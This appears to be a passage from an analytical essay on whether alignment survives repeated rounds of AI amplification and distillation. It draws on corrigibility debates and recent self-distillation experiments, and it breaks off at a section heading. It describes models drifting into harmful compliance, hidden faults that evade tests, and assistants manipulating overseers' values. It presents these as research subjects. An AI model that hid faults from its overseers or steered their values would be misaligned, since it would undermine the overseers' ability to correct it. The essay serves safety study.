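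The simplest calculation treats the property as something a system either has or lacks. If each round preserves it with probability 0.99, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds, and nothing restores it once it is lost, the chance that it survives n rounds is 0.99ⁿ. That is 0.90 for ten rounds and 0.37 for a hundred. For a 99% chance of surviving a hundred rounds, each round would have to preserve it with probability 0.9999.

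Engineers use much the same method every time, so real rounds aren't independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the method always works and a 50% chance that it works 98% of the time. The average chance of success in one round is still 0.99, but the chance that all of a hundred rounds succeed is now 0.57. Early successes are then evidence that the method is sound, provided engineers can tell a success from a failure. They are weaker evidence about later rounds, where the students are more capable and the lawyer can check less.

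An assistant can also have a little of a fault, as when A[2] flatters the lawyer slightly. Let e[n] be the amount of misalignment in A[n], for example the share of its answers that serve some end the lawyer doesn't share. A simple model of one round is

e[n+1] = a·e[n] + b,

where b is the new error that the round adds and a is the factor by which it multiplies inherited error. If A[0] has no error, then after n rounds

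e[n] = b(1 − aⁿ) / (1 − a),

or simply nb if a is exactly 1. The table shows what happens when every round adds 0.01.

| a | Error after 10 rounds | Error after 50 rounds | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Settles at 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | Settles at 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | Grows by 0.01 per round |
| 1.2 | 0.26 | Off the scale | Passes 1 in round 17 |

The value of a depends on how the team works. Suppose the lawyer consults ten copies per review, and a faulty answer from any of them spoils the review unless she catches it. If she catches a share c of the faulty answers, then a is about 10 × (1 − c), as long as faults are rare. Catching 95% gives a = 0.5, and catching 88% gives a = 1.2, which is enough to make the fault rate grow with each round instead of leveling off. Both catch rates are hard to achieve, given how often people without feedback accepted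 wrong answers in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

The assistant's initial error also matters less when a is low. With a = 0.5, an initial error of 0.30 falls to 0.03 after five rounds. With a = 1.2, ten rounds multiply any initial error by about six.

But *a* can change between rounds. If it is 0.5 for ten rounds and then rises to 1.2 because the lawyer can no longer follow the work, the error grows from 0.02 to 0.38 over the next ten rounds. The low error in the first ten rounds would not have predicted this increase.

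### Why a corrigible system might correct its own drift

Christiano's reason to expect *a* to be below 1 is corrigibility, the disposition to keep the operator informed, in charge and able to correct the system. He argues in *Corrigibility* that an ordinary agent wants any successor it builds to share its own preferences. If those preferences are a distorted version of the overseer's, the distortion persists, and further imperfect copying may add to it. A corrigible agent instead wants its successor to share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows them only roughly, it knows that she would want the approximation to improve.

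A wide range of starting points therefore leads toward the same place, which Christiano calls a broad basin of attraction. He compares the usual picture of alignment to walking along a balance beam, where any slip means a fall, and his own to walking along the bottom of a ravine. For example, A[3] might wrongly believe that the lawyer always prefers short reviews. If it is corrigible, it tells her what it left out and asks whether she minds, and her answer corrects the examples that train A[4].

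Christiano applies the same reasoning to amplification. The values of a growing team may drift, but the team will keep trying to correct the drift unless it is large enough to break corrigibility itself. This lets him treat failures as separate events instead of worrying about every slight change. In effect, he can reuse the first calculation with a higher p, which is now the chance that a round leaves the system inside the basin. If one round in a thousand pushes the system out, its chance of staying in through fifty rounds is 95%.

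He also expects the disposition to get more reliable as systems become more capable. To respect the lawyer's control, an assistant has to predict that she would object to a plan that misleads her. Christiano thinks this is easier than inventing the deception, so an assistant clever enough to deceive her should be able to predict her objection. The argument covers only inputs like those in training, and he relies on adversarial training for other inputs. It also establishes only that the assistant would know she objects, while the disposition that has to survive repeated rounds is caring about her objection.

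Christiano called the picture of a basin a simplification. He had no doubt that some small changes to a mind would take it out of the basin, and he described the task as designing agents whose likely successors all stay inside. The basin therefore depends partly on how developers design the agents.

### When the fault affects the correction

Self-correction requires an assistant that is both willing and able to find its faults, and a fault can interfere with either. Suppose that A[n]'s errors also make it worse at helping the lawyer find errors, so that a is no longer fixed but equals 0.5 + 5e[n]. With 0.01 of new error per round, a system that starts with no error settles at about 0.028. If an accident raises the error to 0.05, it falls back over the following rounds. If the accident raises it to 0.10, the error grows to 0.11, 0.13 and 0.15 in the next three rounds and passes 1 by the seventh.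 The edge of the basin, above which the error keeps growing, is at about 0.072. If the new error per round rises above 0.0125, the basin disappears and the error grows without limit from any starting point.

Other faults never trigger the correction, even though it still works. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (Gillen, 2025) makes this objection to iterative development in general. Engineers improve a system by testing it, understanding what went wrong and designing a fix. Gillen expects this loop to solve the detectable problems quickly and then "run out of fuel", because the remaining problems will appear only in conditions that nobody can test yet.

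He compares the problem to that of a shipbuilder who can test only on a lake but has to promise that the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests reveal leaks and drag but not what a storm does to rusted bolts, so the builder needs a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. For an AI system, the storm corresponds to the period after it has helped run many research projects, improved its own design and thought hard about why it does what it does.

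One of Gillen's examples is an agent that behaves well because it imagines what an overseer would approve of, but it does this only when it thinks the overseer knows more than it does. While the agent is weaker than the overseer, it looks perfectly deferential. As it learns, it stops deferring, and earlier tests may not have revealed any fault.

Gillen also argues that the usual repair can make things worse. The easiest way to remove bad behaviour is to train against examples of it, but engineers then can't tell whether they removed the cause or taught the system to pass the test. An extension of the model splits the 0.01 of new error per round into 0.009 that is visible and 0.001 that is hidden. The overseer halves the total visible error each round, and nothing corrects the hidden error. Visible error settles at 0.018, while hidden error reaches 0.05 after fifty rounds. If a tenth of the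 visible error that engineers remove becomes hidden, hidden error reaches about 0.09, but the engineers still see visible error settle at 0.018.

The corrigible assistant is supposed to help by reporting faults that the engineers can't see. But Gillen points out that before conditions change, the assistant is mostly guessing about the future too. A commenter asked why the assistant couldn't run into a problem while it still wants to help, and report it then. Gillen agreed that this could happen when the change is gradual, as it might be in the imagined-overseer example. But he thought most changes would be more sudden, since people who notice that they don't endorse a habit usually notice all at once. The commenter replied that people often take a long time to drop a habit after that, and that people who leave a religion often do so in stages, with suspicions long before the end. Gillen accepted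 this as a decent analogy.

I think the reply successfully defends the basin argument for faults that develop slowly compared with the length of a round. Small rounds help because they give the assistant and the lawyer more chances to notice a change before it is complete. The reply doesn't cover sudden changes, or faults present from the start that have no effect until conditions change. For those, someone has to inspect the student, as premise (3*) requires. Gillen considers the iterative path "near guaranteed to fail". He reached this estimate by imagining designs that would pass every test and still go wrong, and he acknowledges that deliberately searching for flaws could exaggerate the danger. One commenter who had shared some of Christiano's optimism came to agree that there wasn't much of a basin.

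Another possible protection is to check an output by comparing the probabilities that several models give it, as Kalai (2025) proposes in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. With two models, the chance of an unsafe output is then at most some multiple of the chance under the safer one, even if no test could detect the harm. The method requires at least one model to have stayed safe, and it may decline to answer when the models have too little in common.

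Engineers could use it to check A[6] against an assistant from an earlier round, but the more A[6] has improved, the less its answers will overlap with the older model's. Checking each assistant only against the one before it would keep the overlap high, but the multiples would compound. If the bound doubles every round, it is 1,024 times weaker after ten rounds.

### A safe model that learned from itself

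*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, October 2026) reports the most direct experiment on repeated rounds. It used one model as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a request with a harmless cue, such as the word "Excellent", and the student learns to give the teacher's answers from the request alone. The updated student then becomes the next teacher.

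They trained two open 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Phi-4, on 20 harmful requests that both models initially refused or answered safely. They then tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests that did not include the 20. The table gives the share of these 440 requests that each model complied with when the teacher wrote the training answers.

| Training | Qwen3 14B | Phi-4 14B |
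|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 26% |
| 20 harmful requests, cue "Excellent" | 97% | 94% |
| 5 harmful and 15 random harmless requests, same cue | 72% | 90% |
| Selected harmless requests only, same cue | 83% | 70% |

The cue "I like Owls" had a similarly strong effect, with Phi-4 reaching 89%. Neither cue encourages compliance by itself. When the researchers added one to the requests without training, the original models complied about as often as before or less often. Training with a control cue, "Do not help with my request", left compliance about the same or lowered it. In a variant where the student writes the training answers and the teacher only supplies its probabilities for each word, "Excellent" still raised compliance to between 47% and 57%.

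To make the setting more realistic, Abdel Sadek and colleagues replaced the fixed cue with messages from a simulated user, played by another model that was told to accept refusals. Qwen3's compliance rose to as much as 64% when the user said before each answer that it preferred clear or useful explanations, and to as much as 55% when the user praised each answer afterwards. The user had to be positive about whatever Qwen3 wrote, so it praised refusals at first and also praised harmful answers once they appeared.

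Harmless requests needed more effort, because randomly chosen ones caused no misalignment in preliminary tests. The researchers calculated which requests would push the model's weights toward the answers of an already misaligned model, and trained on those. The results were milder on StrongREJECT, a benchmark that also scores how harmful an answer is. Qwen3's score rose from 11% to 24% and Phi-4's from 4% to 21%. This shows that harmless data can be enough to cause misalignment, but not that it often is, because the researchers searched for the worst cases.

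In the reverse search, training on the 20 harmless requests with the lowest risk scores lowered Qwen3's compliance to 28% or less but raised Phi-4's to about 50%. This result fits poorly with the preliminary finding about random requests, and it means the score is an unreliable filter.

The effect depended on repetition. When the original model remained the teacher throughout, compliance didn't rise, and ordinary training on its 20 safe answers slightly lowered it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of an answer's first few words, the student learns this change, and the cue then shifts the new teacher a little further. The measured changes were concentrated in the first few words, where earlier research had found that safety training has most of its effect.

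Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a compliant opening is 1 in 1,000 and the cue multiplies the odds by 1.5. A student of a fixed teacher ends up at 1.5 in 1,000. If every student becomes the next teacher, the chance reaches one-half after 17 rounds. The control cue would push the odds the other way. This explanation is still only a hypothesis, and it has to account for harmless cues that did not make the original models more compliant and sometimes made them less so.

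The effect grew with size in the Qwen3 family. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, became less compliant, while compliance in the largest, with 32 billion, rose by 64 percentage points. The researchers think larger models respond more strongly to the cue. Smaller models were also more compliant to begin with, so they had less room to get worse. The 14-billion-parameter models did as well as before on school mathematics and following instructions.

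As a test of iterated amplification, the experiment has several limits. Nobody checked any round. A lawyer reading the training answers to the harmful requests would easily have seen refusals turn into instructions, but she would probably have found nothing wrong with the answers to the selected harmless requests. The teacher was also no wiser than the student, because it had only one word of praise where amplification would use a person with a team of helpers. And each round was a single small correction to the weights based on one answer. Qwen3 reached 97% after about 120 rounds, which together may be less training than one round of distillation.

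The benchmarks measure refusal, not intent. A model that explains how to build a bomb may be trying to do what its user wants, even though its developers want something else. Nothing in the results indicates that the models acquired aims of their own.

The reported figures also come from the point in training where each setting had the highest combined score for harmful compliance on a separate set of questions. The researchers excluded models that produced gibberish more than 5% of the time, and the models eventually collapsed into gibberish with more training. Choosing the worst point overstates how bad a typical run would be, but it makes the control cue's result more convincing, because compliance stayed low even there.

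Even with these limits, the experiment shows that a safe starting model, a harmless cue and safe initial answers do not guarantee that the loop stays safe, so they are not enough to establish premise (4). In the terms of the recurrence, each update added a little error and nothing in the loop removed it.

### Assistants that become worse teachers

Repeated self-distillation can also destroy the skills it is meant to improve. In *ReSAIL* (September 2026), Jin, Xu and colleagues studied agents that carry out simulated household tasks or craft items in a text game. In each cycle, an agent attempts a set of tasks and summarizes the lessons from each attempt. It then trains to act without the summaries as it would with them.

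With one existing method, OEL, the larger of the two models tested began with a 57% success rate on unfamiliar household tasks. It reached 67% after one cycle, so a test at that point would have suggested that the training worked, but it fell to 62% after the second cycle and 41% after the third. OEL scored lower after the third cycle than after the first in all six combinations of model and task set, and a second method, SDPO, did so in five.

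Jin and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the model's two roles. It has to act without notes, and in the next cycle it has to act with them as the teacher. Training compares only how it acts without notes, but both roles use the same weights, so improving one can damage the other. When Jin and colleagues gave the successive models identical notes, success with notes also fell over the cycles.

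Their main remedy is to penalize changes in how the student acts with notes, compared with the teacher at the start of the cycle. They also train only on the steps where the notes make the most difference. In a test with the smaller model, success with notes fell from 61.5% after the first cycle to 44.8% after the third without the penalty, and rose from 58.9% to 70.3% with it. With the full method, the larger model's success without notes rose from 71% to 78% over the three cycles.

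Penalizing changes in how the student acts without notes worked almost as well in ordinary use (65.9% after three cycles, against 67.2%), so the two-jobs explanation accounts for only part of the benefit. The reported variation comes from sampling each trained model's actions several times, so it does not measure how much the results would differ if the researchers repeated the training.

The lawyer's assistants also have two jobs. Engineers train A[4] to write complete reviews, but in the next round the lawyer needs it to answer her narrow questions, point out problems and perhaps help inspect A[5]. A[4] could match the team's reviews perfectly and still be a less candid helper than A[3]. The induction works only if the property holds in the assistant's next job, and comparing reviews doesn't test that.

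The models that Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained lost their refusals but kept their ordinary skills, while the agents that Jin and colleagues trained lost the skills themselves. In both experiments, the drift came from a loop in which the teacher changed along with the student, and keeping an earlier teacher reduced it. One group used a teacher that never changed, which prevented the misalignment but would also limit the student to what the original model could do with a cue. The other penalized each model for departing from its immediate predecessor. This allows improvement, but because each model is compared only with the one before it, a slow drift could still accumulate over many cycles.

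Research on models trained on their own output suggests that real data can serve as another kind of anchor. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe how common patterns take over in such loops while rare ones disappear, often within a few rounds. In a simple mathematical model of the loop with no fresh data, only one output eventually remains, and each output's chance of surviving equals its original share. If the lawyer's team gives a warning 1% of the time, there is a 99% chance that the final model never warns and a 1% chance that it always does. The studies they review find that adding enough real data in every round can keep the process stable. Xie and Hu add that nobody yet knows whether traits passed on by subliminal learning persist over several rounds.

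Iterated amplification has a source of fresh data that self-distillation lacks, because the same lawyer takes part in every round. Suppose a share m of each round's training examples reflects her sound judgment, and the rest repeat whatever errors the assistants have inherited. Then a = 1 − m, and the error settles at b/m. If b, the new error per round, is 0.01, the error settles at 0.02 when half the examples are hers and 0.10 when a tenth are. When only one in a hundred is hers, the formula gives 1, so her examples provide no protection. Examples from the model that predicts her answers wouldn't count toward m. Her answers would also have to be sound on questions she can't answer without the assistants whose errors she is supposed to correct.

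## Intent without correct values: what success would deliver

Suppose the lawyer's answers stay sound, each round loses almost nothing, and the last assistant is trying to do what its overseer wants. Premise (5) is that this is good enough. It probably is for a supply contract, because the company knows roughly what it wants and will learn within a few years whether the advice was good. Premise (5) is harder to believe for longer and vaguer tasks.

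Suppose the trustees of a charity ask the final system to manage the charity's $100 million endowment for a century and do as much good as possible, though they have only a loose idea of what that means. A system with preserved intent tries to do what the trustees want, keeps them informed and accepts correction, but it can misjudge their wishes. A system with correct values knows what the trustees would want if they had all the facts and thought them through, and it acts on that.

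| Year | Event | Manager with preserved intent | Manager with correct values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | An investment turns out to be a fraud | Sells it | Sells it |
| 20 | The trustees ask which causes are best | Explains the options, which shapes what they come to want | Funds the causes they would choose on reflection |
| 45 | An earthquake strikes while nobody can reach the trustees | Guesses | Makes the choice they would endorse |
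| 70 | A bad moral argument wins over the new trustees | Warns them if it sees the flaw, then complies | Keeps to the sound values |

The managers agree in most of an endowment's daily business, as they do in the case of fraud. They differ when the trustees' wishes are unformed or when something can change those wishes.

### Armstrong's criticism

In March 2018, Armstrong questioned whether "preserving alignment" was a meaningful goal, though he had no real objection to distillation. He argued that most agents are aligned only in certain circumstances and up to a certain level of power. A spam filter, for example, is aligned with its users as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages.

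Let T[n] be the tasks that A[n] attempts and P[n] the policies it can choose from. Armstrong accepted that some process could probably guarantee that if A[n] is aligned on T[n] using P[n], then A[n+1] is too. But A[n+1] will take on larger tasks with more options, so the scheme needs it to be aligned on T[n+1] using P[n+1], which is a different and much harder requirement. A commenter gave the example of an AI that gives no weight to how much energy it uses and needs ten times more after every round. If it starts at 1 watt, nobody will mind for several rounds, but after ten it needs 10 gigawatts.

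Armstrong was more worried about values. He considers human preferences underdefined, contradictory and easy to manipulate. In late rounds, the overseer would rely on her assistants to summarise information and predict the results of policies, and their choice of words could lead her to any decision. A bias they all shared would be enough, even if they didn't conspire. The overseer would also settle contradictions among her values more or less at random, and a value that she didn't think of at the crucial moment might be lost for good. If she endorsed friendship without defining it in detail, the world might end up with an empty ritual instead.

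Even an overseer with good motives could teach the assistants to manipulate people. She might distrust whoever will oversee later rounds and use her assistants to push those people in what she considers the right direction. The next assistant would then learn to do the same.

Armstrong concluded that the rounds amount to a random walk through possible minds, with no reason to expect it to end at a good one. Dai objected that this ignored corrigibility, which Christiano relies on to keep the walk on course. In reply, Armstrong described a valet whose ageing billionaire employer wants to give his money to a good charity but has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good. The valet could emphasise low administrative costs, appeal to the billionaire's emotions, or steer him toward health or animals. All of these fit the billionaire's current ideas, but each would leave him with different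 values.

A ban on lies and threats wouldn't help much if the valet could persuade the billionaire of anything in an hour of pleasant conversation. Armstrong therefore thinks we have to judge the valet by what the billionaire comes to value, compared with some ideal version of that outcome. To meet that standard, the valet must already have worked out most of the billionaire's true values, and could then simply act on them.

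Shah answered in the comments on Armstrong's post that corrigibility also concerns motives. The valet is corrigible if it brings up administrative costs because the billionaire is frugal, but not if it does so because such charities are easier for it to evaluate. Ideally, the valet would describe the different ways the billionaire might be persuaded and ask which he would endorse. This is a good answer to the manipulation objection, but the billionaire's eventual values would still depend on which options the valet thought of.

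Armstrong later discussed the scheme with Christiano, who confirmed that by an aligned agent he meant one that takes no unaligned actions and judges more capable agents in a way that preserves this property. Armstrong agreed that such a property passes from round to round. But he expected any specific version to fail the induction, to be too narrow to be useful, or to already contain everything people value, so that the induction achieved nothing. If a version avoided all three problems, he expected it to need only a round or two. A commenter replied that this is plausible for agents that maximise a simple score, but that early assistants might instead want to help, know that they don't know how, and therefore ask.

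### Whether the values are already inside

In the discussion of Christiano's prize, Langlois argued for skipping the rounds of amplification and distillation, reasoning first from values rather than corrigibility. If the final system is aligned with H, it must contain H's values at least implicitly, recoverable by studying its behaviour. The same must then be true of every earlier assistant, so amplification and distillation must both preserve those values. But a method that provably preserved them could probably also extract them from H directly.

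Another participant replied that this misunderstands what the scheme preserves. In the version where the overseer sees only small pieces of each task, A[1] couldn't learn her values. It is supposed to learn to be helpful and to leave the user in charge. An assistant could learn someone's values only after many amplifications, and that person might be a user who isn't the overseer.

The reply is right that an agent can aim at something without knowing what it is. Armstrong allows that an AI could conclude that a person should value whatever is written on a paper in a safe, even if the AI hasn't read the paper. The endowment's manager could begin with little knowledge of what the trustees value and learn more over the decades, but this helps only if the manager learns enough before it has to act.

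The earthquake in year 45 is a case where it might not. Suppose the fund still holds $100 million and earns 5% a year above inflation. A grant of $50 million would save thousands of lives if it arrived today, but nobody can reach the trustees until tomorrow. The same money would grow to about $730 million if it stayed invested until year 100. The choice depends on how the trustees weigh people alive now against people in the future. If they have never considered this, the manager can't have learned their answer and can only predict how they would think about the question. A wrong prediction could cost thousands of lives even though the manager's intentions were good.

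Christiano accepts this. In his exchange with Dai under Armstrong's post, he wrote that he doesn't "think you can avoid the risk of error" when a situation requires a hasty moral judgment, whether people deliberate alone or with an AI's help. He wants AI to help people in the way they want to be helped, and he doesn't expect it to eliminate moral mistakes. Dai thought this made his own request sound more unrealistic than it was. He wanted an AI to be as competent at moral philosophy as at science, technology and persuasion.

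The trustees could reduce the risk by deciding in advance how much the manager may spend in an emergency. That covers earthquakes, but not emergencies they fail to imagine.

### How a helpful system could corrupt values

The first manager's help can also change what the trustees want. Dai worried that AI could give people power faster than their moral development can keep up, a version of the saying that power corrupts. He also worried about new options that parts of the human mind can't resist, such as much stronger versions of addictive games and social media. A system could offer these simply because people ask for them.

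Christiano proposed testing for manipulation by asking the AI what it is trying to achieve in a conversation. If it says it wants him to believe X, he can tell it not to influence his beliefs in ways he doesn't endorse. If it lies, he can ask related questions until the answers conflict. To keep fooling him, the AI would need an elaborate set of lies, which would be a far more blatant failure than the original manipulation.

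Dai answered with a case in which nobody lies. The AI says that, by its best understanding of moral philosophy, Christiano probably should value X, and it offers to explain the arguments on both sides. But its understanding is slightly biased because it gives some kinds of argument too much weight, and its effort to present everything clearly makes the arguments very convincing. Christiano could ask any number of questions, get honest answers, find nothing wrong and still end up with a false belief about what he should value. The same thing happens to the endowment's new trustees if the manager shares the flaw in the argument and so can't warn them.

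The case also raises the question of whether the trustees' original or current wishes count. If the manager serves the trustees as they were in year 1, nothing pushes it back toward their original views after it has changed their minds. If it serves the current trustees, it can influence the standard by which they judge it. Christiano chose the current user because otherwise imperfect systems would have no tendency to correct themselves. He wants the system to change people's values only in ways they want, so that they are no worse off than if they had reflected without it. Dai replied that people may have little idea how they want their values to change, which leaves the choice to the AI's own tendencies. Small errors could then compound. Christiano agreed that corrigibility doesn't solve this, but he considered the problem a much lower priority than corrigibility.

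He agreed that AI would affect people's values more than past changes have, but he doubted that an aligned AI would be unusually disruptive, because it would try to limit the damage. He thought it plausible that AI would cause less change that people don't endorse than new kinds of jobs, compulsory schooling, weaker family ties and declining religion did over the past few centuries. In a related exchange, he asked why people who can make moral progress today would lose that ability once they had powerful assistants. The critic he was answering thought the answer depended on who controlled the assistants. The critic argued that good ideas spread because some powerful people listen to reasonable people and other powerful people then listen to them, and that a group with far more power than everyone else might never need to listen.

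Christiano's comparison with history is fair but only partly reassuring. People had generations to argue about schooling and religion, while an AI might change many people's views within a few years. The endowment's trustees, for example, might all take advice from one system and so absorb the same bias.

### What counts as irreversible

Shah's rule is that a system should avoid irreversible, high-impact acts while it helps people understand their values. Following this rule requires more knowledge of those values than it seems to. Dai pointed out that nobody can reverse all the consequences of an action. When we call an action reversible, we mean that we can make up for the consequences that matter, so judging whether an action is reversible requires knowing which ones those are.

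The endowment shows how much this can matter. If the manager spends 5% of the fund each year, the fund stays at $100 million and pays out $5 million a year. If the manager spends nothing, the fund grows to about $13 billion by year 100. Two trustees might both tell the manager to avoid irreversible harm but disagree about whether it should spend. Saving looks like the cautious choice to a trustee who cares equally about people in every period, since later grants can make up for earlier ones. A trustee who cares most about people who are hungry now would want the manager to spend, because each year of saving does harm that no later grant can repair.

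Dai thought the rule could work only if the system was already fairly sure of people's values. Another participant disagreed. His approach penalises a system for changing how well it could achieve a range of goals, and these can be simple or even random goals instead of human ones. He reported unpublished experiments in which this produced the desired behaviour, and he expected the loss from leaving out complicated human values to be mostly negligible.

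Such a penalty should stop the manager from betting the whole fund on one company, because a bankrupt fund is useless for almost any goal. But it might not discourage the manager from leaving the money invested during a famine, since a large fund remains useful for almost any goal. The penalty would therefore protect the trustees from sudden, obvious losses better than from harm caused by waiting.

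### Questions that deliberation may not settle

Even with plenty of time, the trustees might not find out what they ought to value. Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, argued that a good long-term future requires right answers to many philosophical questions that people find hard. He listed five ways this could happen:

1. People solve the problems first and program the answers into the AI.
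2. People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that in. He calls this solving metaphilosophy.
3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from people or from simulations of them.
4. Everyone agrees to halt technological progress at some point after AI but before space colonisation, and people deliberate for thousands or millions of years.
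5. AIs are corrigible to their users, and enough users care about philosophy to keep working on it while nothing disastrous happens.

Preserved intent leads to the fifth. Dai doubted it because users must stay safe from both deliberate and accidental corruption of their values, and he had seen no plausible plan for that which didn't require hard philosophy. A corrigible system would not necessarily reverse the damage. If the trustees' values become corrupted in year 70, the manager serves the corrupted values from then on. A system that understood philosophical reasoning, or consulted idealised versions of the trustees, could in principle restore the lost values.

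One commenter objected that lists of the only possible ways to do something usually reflect a lack of imagination. Dai answered that these were the ways he and others had thought of, and that when every plausible approach to a problem looks hard, that is evidence the problem is hard. Another commenter asked whether a pretty good future needs all the answers. Dai accepted that there was a significant chance it didn't, but he wouldn't rely on that. He also thought it fairly likely that people would need at least a hundred years of reflection, which is the whole life of the endowment.

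Dai and Shah disagreed most about whether AI would speed up philosophy as much as technology. Dai expected technology to gain more, because engineers can test ideas by experiment, while philosophers have no comparable way to find their mistakes. He also expected developers to spend more on technical ability, since customers will pay for it. Shah expected AI systems to have roughly the same mix of abilities as people. He thought the gap between the two fields might even narrow, because people are only just capable of philosophy and so have more room to improve at it. He called this intuition fragile and probably wrong.

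Shah also suggested in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* that the overseer and a corrigible AI could work on metaphilosophy together. Dai thought such an AI might not help much, because metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, and if people had made little progress on it by then, they couldn't tell whether the AI was helping or leading them astray.

In a separate exchange, Dai and Christiano discussed what trustees can safely delegate. Suppose the trustees say they want to discover their true values by following a certain teacher, and ask the manager to arrange it. Dai argued that if moral questions have true answers, a philosophically capable manager could warn them that the teacher is likely to lead them away from those answers. If morality is only a matter of preference, the manager could check only whether they really want the teacher. Christiano saw less difference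 between the two cases, because people can also be wrong about their own preferences when those depend on facts they don't know.

Some philosophical arguments would test either manager. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that evolution gave people their moral beliefs for reasons unrelated to whether those beliefs are true. Such arguments support drastic changes to human values. Dale and Saad hold that an approach to alignment that can't handle these arguments is not a complete solution, and that a system the arguments could turn against people would probably be vulnerable in other ways.

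Preserved intent may be safer in this case. A manager with preserved intent can describe the argument to the trustees and let them decide, while the second manager has to decide for itself whether the argument is sound. Under the table's assumptions it always judges correctly, but a real system built to pursue good values would be at least as likely as people to make a philosophical mistake, and it might then see the trustees' objections as an obstacle.

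### The recent debate over two targets

Seth Herd makes a similar case for intent. In *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion*, he distinguishes value alignment, in which an AI acts independently on values close to ours, from intent alignment, in which it follows the instructions or short-term wishes of particular people. He considers value alignment better almost by definition, but intent alignment much easier to build. According to Herd, people who think alignment is achievable usually mean intent alignment, while their critics respond as if they meant value alignment.

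Herd argues that a highly capable AI's goal could simply be to do what someone else wants, though many people suspect it would need goals of its own. People could then ask it to explain its motives, or tell it to shut down while they correct it. He also expects developers to choose this target whether or not it is wise, because they would prefer an AI that follows their own wishes. The main drawback is that fallible and selfish people would control immensely powerful systems, which they could misuse or use to fight each other.

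*Intent alignment seems incoherent* challenges intent alignment as a target, arguing that people and institutions don't have a single, consistent intent to follow. If an AI manager asks its trustees what "good" means, their answer will contain new ambiguities, and at some point it has to stop asking and use its own judgment. If the trustees request something that would have terrible consequences by their own standards, it has to recognise this and refuse. If someone breaks into the channel the trustees use to send instructions, it has to know what they want by some other means. The essay concludes that an AI that handled all of this well would effectively be following its developers' coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what they would want if they knew everything relevant and had unlimited time to think. An AI that fell short would eventually do something they didn't want.

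Herd answered that he means short-term intent, and agreed that long-term intent is mostly incoherent because people have few long-term intentions. The essay's author thought a hijacked channel would still be a problem in the short term. That is true, but human employees deal with forged instructions without a full theory of their employer's values. A manager that paused when an order looked suspicious would avoid many of the worst cases, if it had time to pause.

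Herd's answer makes intent alignment easier to define but also means that nobody's intention covers the whole century. Each year's trustees would control the endowment, and the manager would faithfully carry out a long series of short-term wishes. Whether that did any good would depend on how the charity chose its trustees and who could remove them. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* makes the corresponding argument about society. It claims that solving intent alignment alone wouldn't reduce the risk of catastrophe enough and might increase it, and that AI should follow values that societies choose democratically.

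Herd hopes that people will eventually use an obedient AI to help build one with good values. In 2018, Armstrong could similarly imagine that the overseer working with A[10] would be better than any person at working out what people value, which he said would in a sense count as success for Christiano's approach. This would also make premise (5) easier to satisfy, because the last system would only have to be good enough to help with that research. But the people in charge would have to stop at A[10] and postpone decisions like the century-long endowment until the research was finished.

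## Gathering evidence for each premise in a real training pipeline

To stop at A[10], or anywhere else, someone must judge whether the latest assistant still has the property. Suppose the company that employs the lawyer brings in an outside reviewer to make that judgment before A[5] helps to train A[6]. A real pipeline may not follow Christiano's recursion exactly, but the reviewer can apply the five premises wherever one generation of models judges, teaches or repairs the next.

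### Writing down the property and the roles

The reviewer first states the property in a form that a test could contradict. For example, he might say that when A[5] reviews a supply or merger contract, it tries to write the review the company wants, tells the lawyer what it left out or was unsure about, and accepts her corrections. "A[5] is aligned" is too vague to test. He also lists what would count as a failure, such as a review that omits a risk the model had noted in its own working. He does this before the results arrive, because otherwise the engineers could explain away almost any bad result as a lack of skill.

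Each part of the property needs its own test. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared how the company's models from o3 to GPT-5.5 scored on a large set of alignment evaluations. The average correlation between two evaluations was only about 0.11, where 1 would mean both rank the models identically. So a good score for resisting flattery, for example, may be only weak evidence of honesty.

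Next he records which system supplies the examples in each round, which one grades them, which one learns, and who can overrule them. This can show that a pipeline differs from the textbook scheme. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to train bad behaviour out of other models. Claude Opus 4.8 devised the training methods and also checked the code for cheating, while Sonnet 4.6 conducted and graded the behavioural audits. The models in training learned mostly from their own answers rather than from a wiser teacher, so the original premise (3) hardly applies. However, a blind spot in Opus 4.8 could affect both the methods and the check on them.

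The record should also cover how each model is used later. OpenAI wants developers to be able to identify every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading answers, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report by IT之家 on OpenAI's training guidelines. If A[3] turns out to favour suppliers, engineers need to know which of A[4]'s training examples A[3] wrote and which of A[5]'s it graded.

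### Re-judging a sample

For premise (1), the developers should already have put the lawyer through the base-case checklist, but her judgment can get worse after training starts. Suppose she and her assistants have approved 20,000 reviews as training examples. The reviewer picks 300 of these at random, adds some that the team rejected, and gives them all to lawyers who don't work on the pipeline and don't see the original verdicts. These lawyers get more time than she had and, where possible, old contracts whose outcomes the company already knows.

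If the reviewer rejects 12 of the 300 approved reviews, about 800 of the 20,000 are probably bad, though anything from 450 to 1,400 is plausible. The reviewer then looks for what the 12 have in common, because A[5] could exploit a consistent grading error, such as approving any review that cites enough clauses, while scattered errors mostly waste examples. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* compares this danger to a student with a less intelligent teacher, who learns to write answers that earn high marks even when the student knows they are wrong.

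### Comparing the team with its parts

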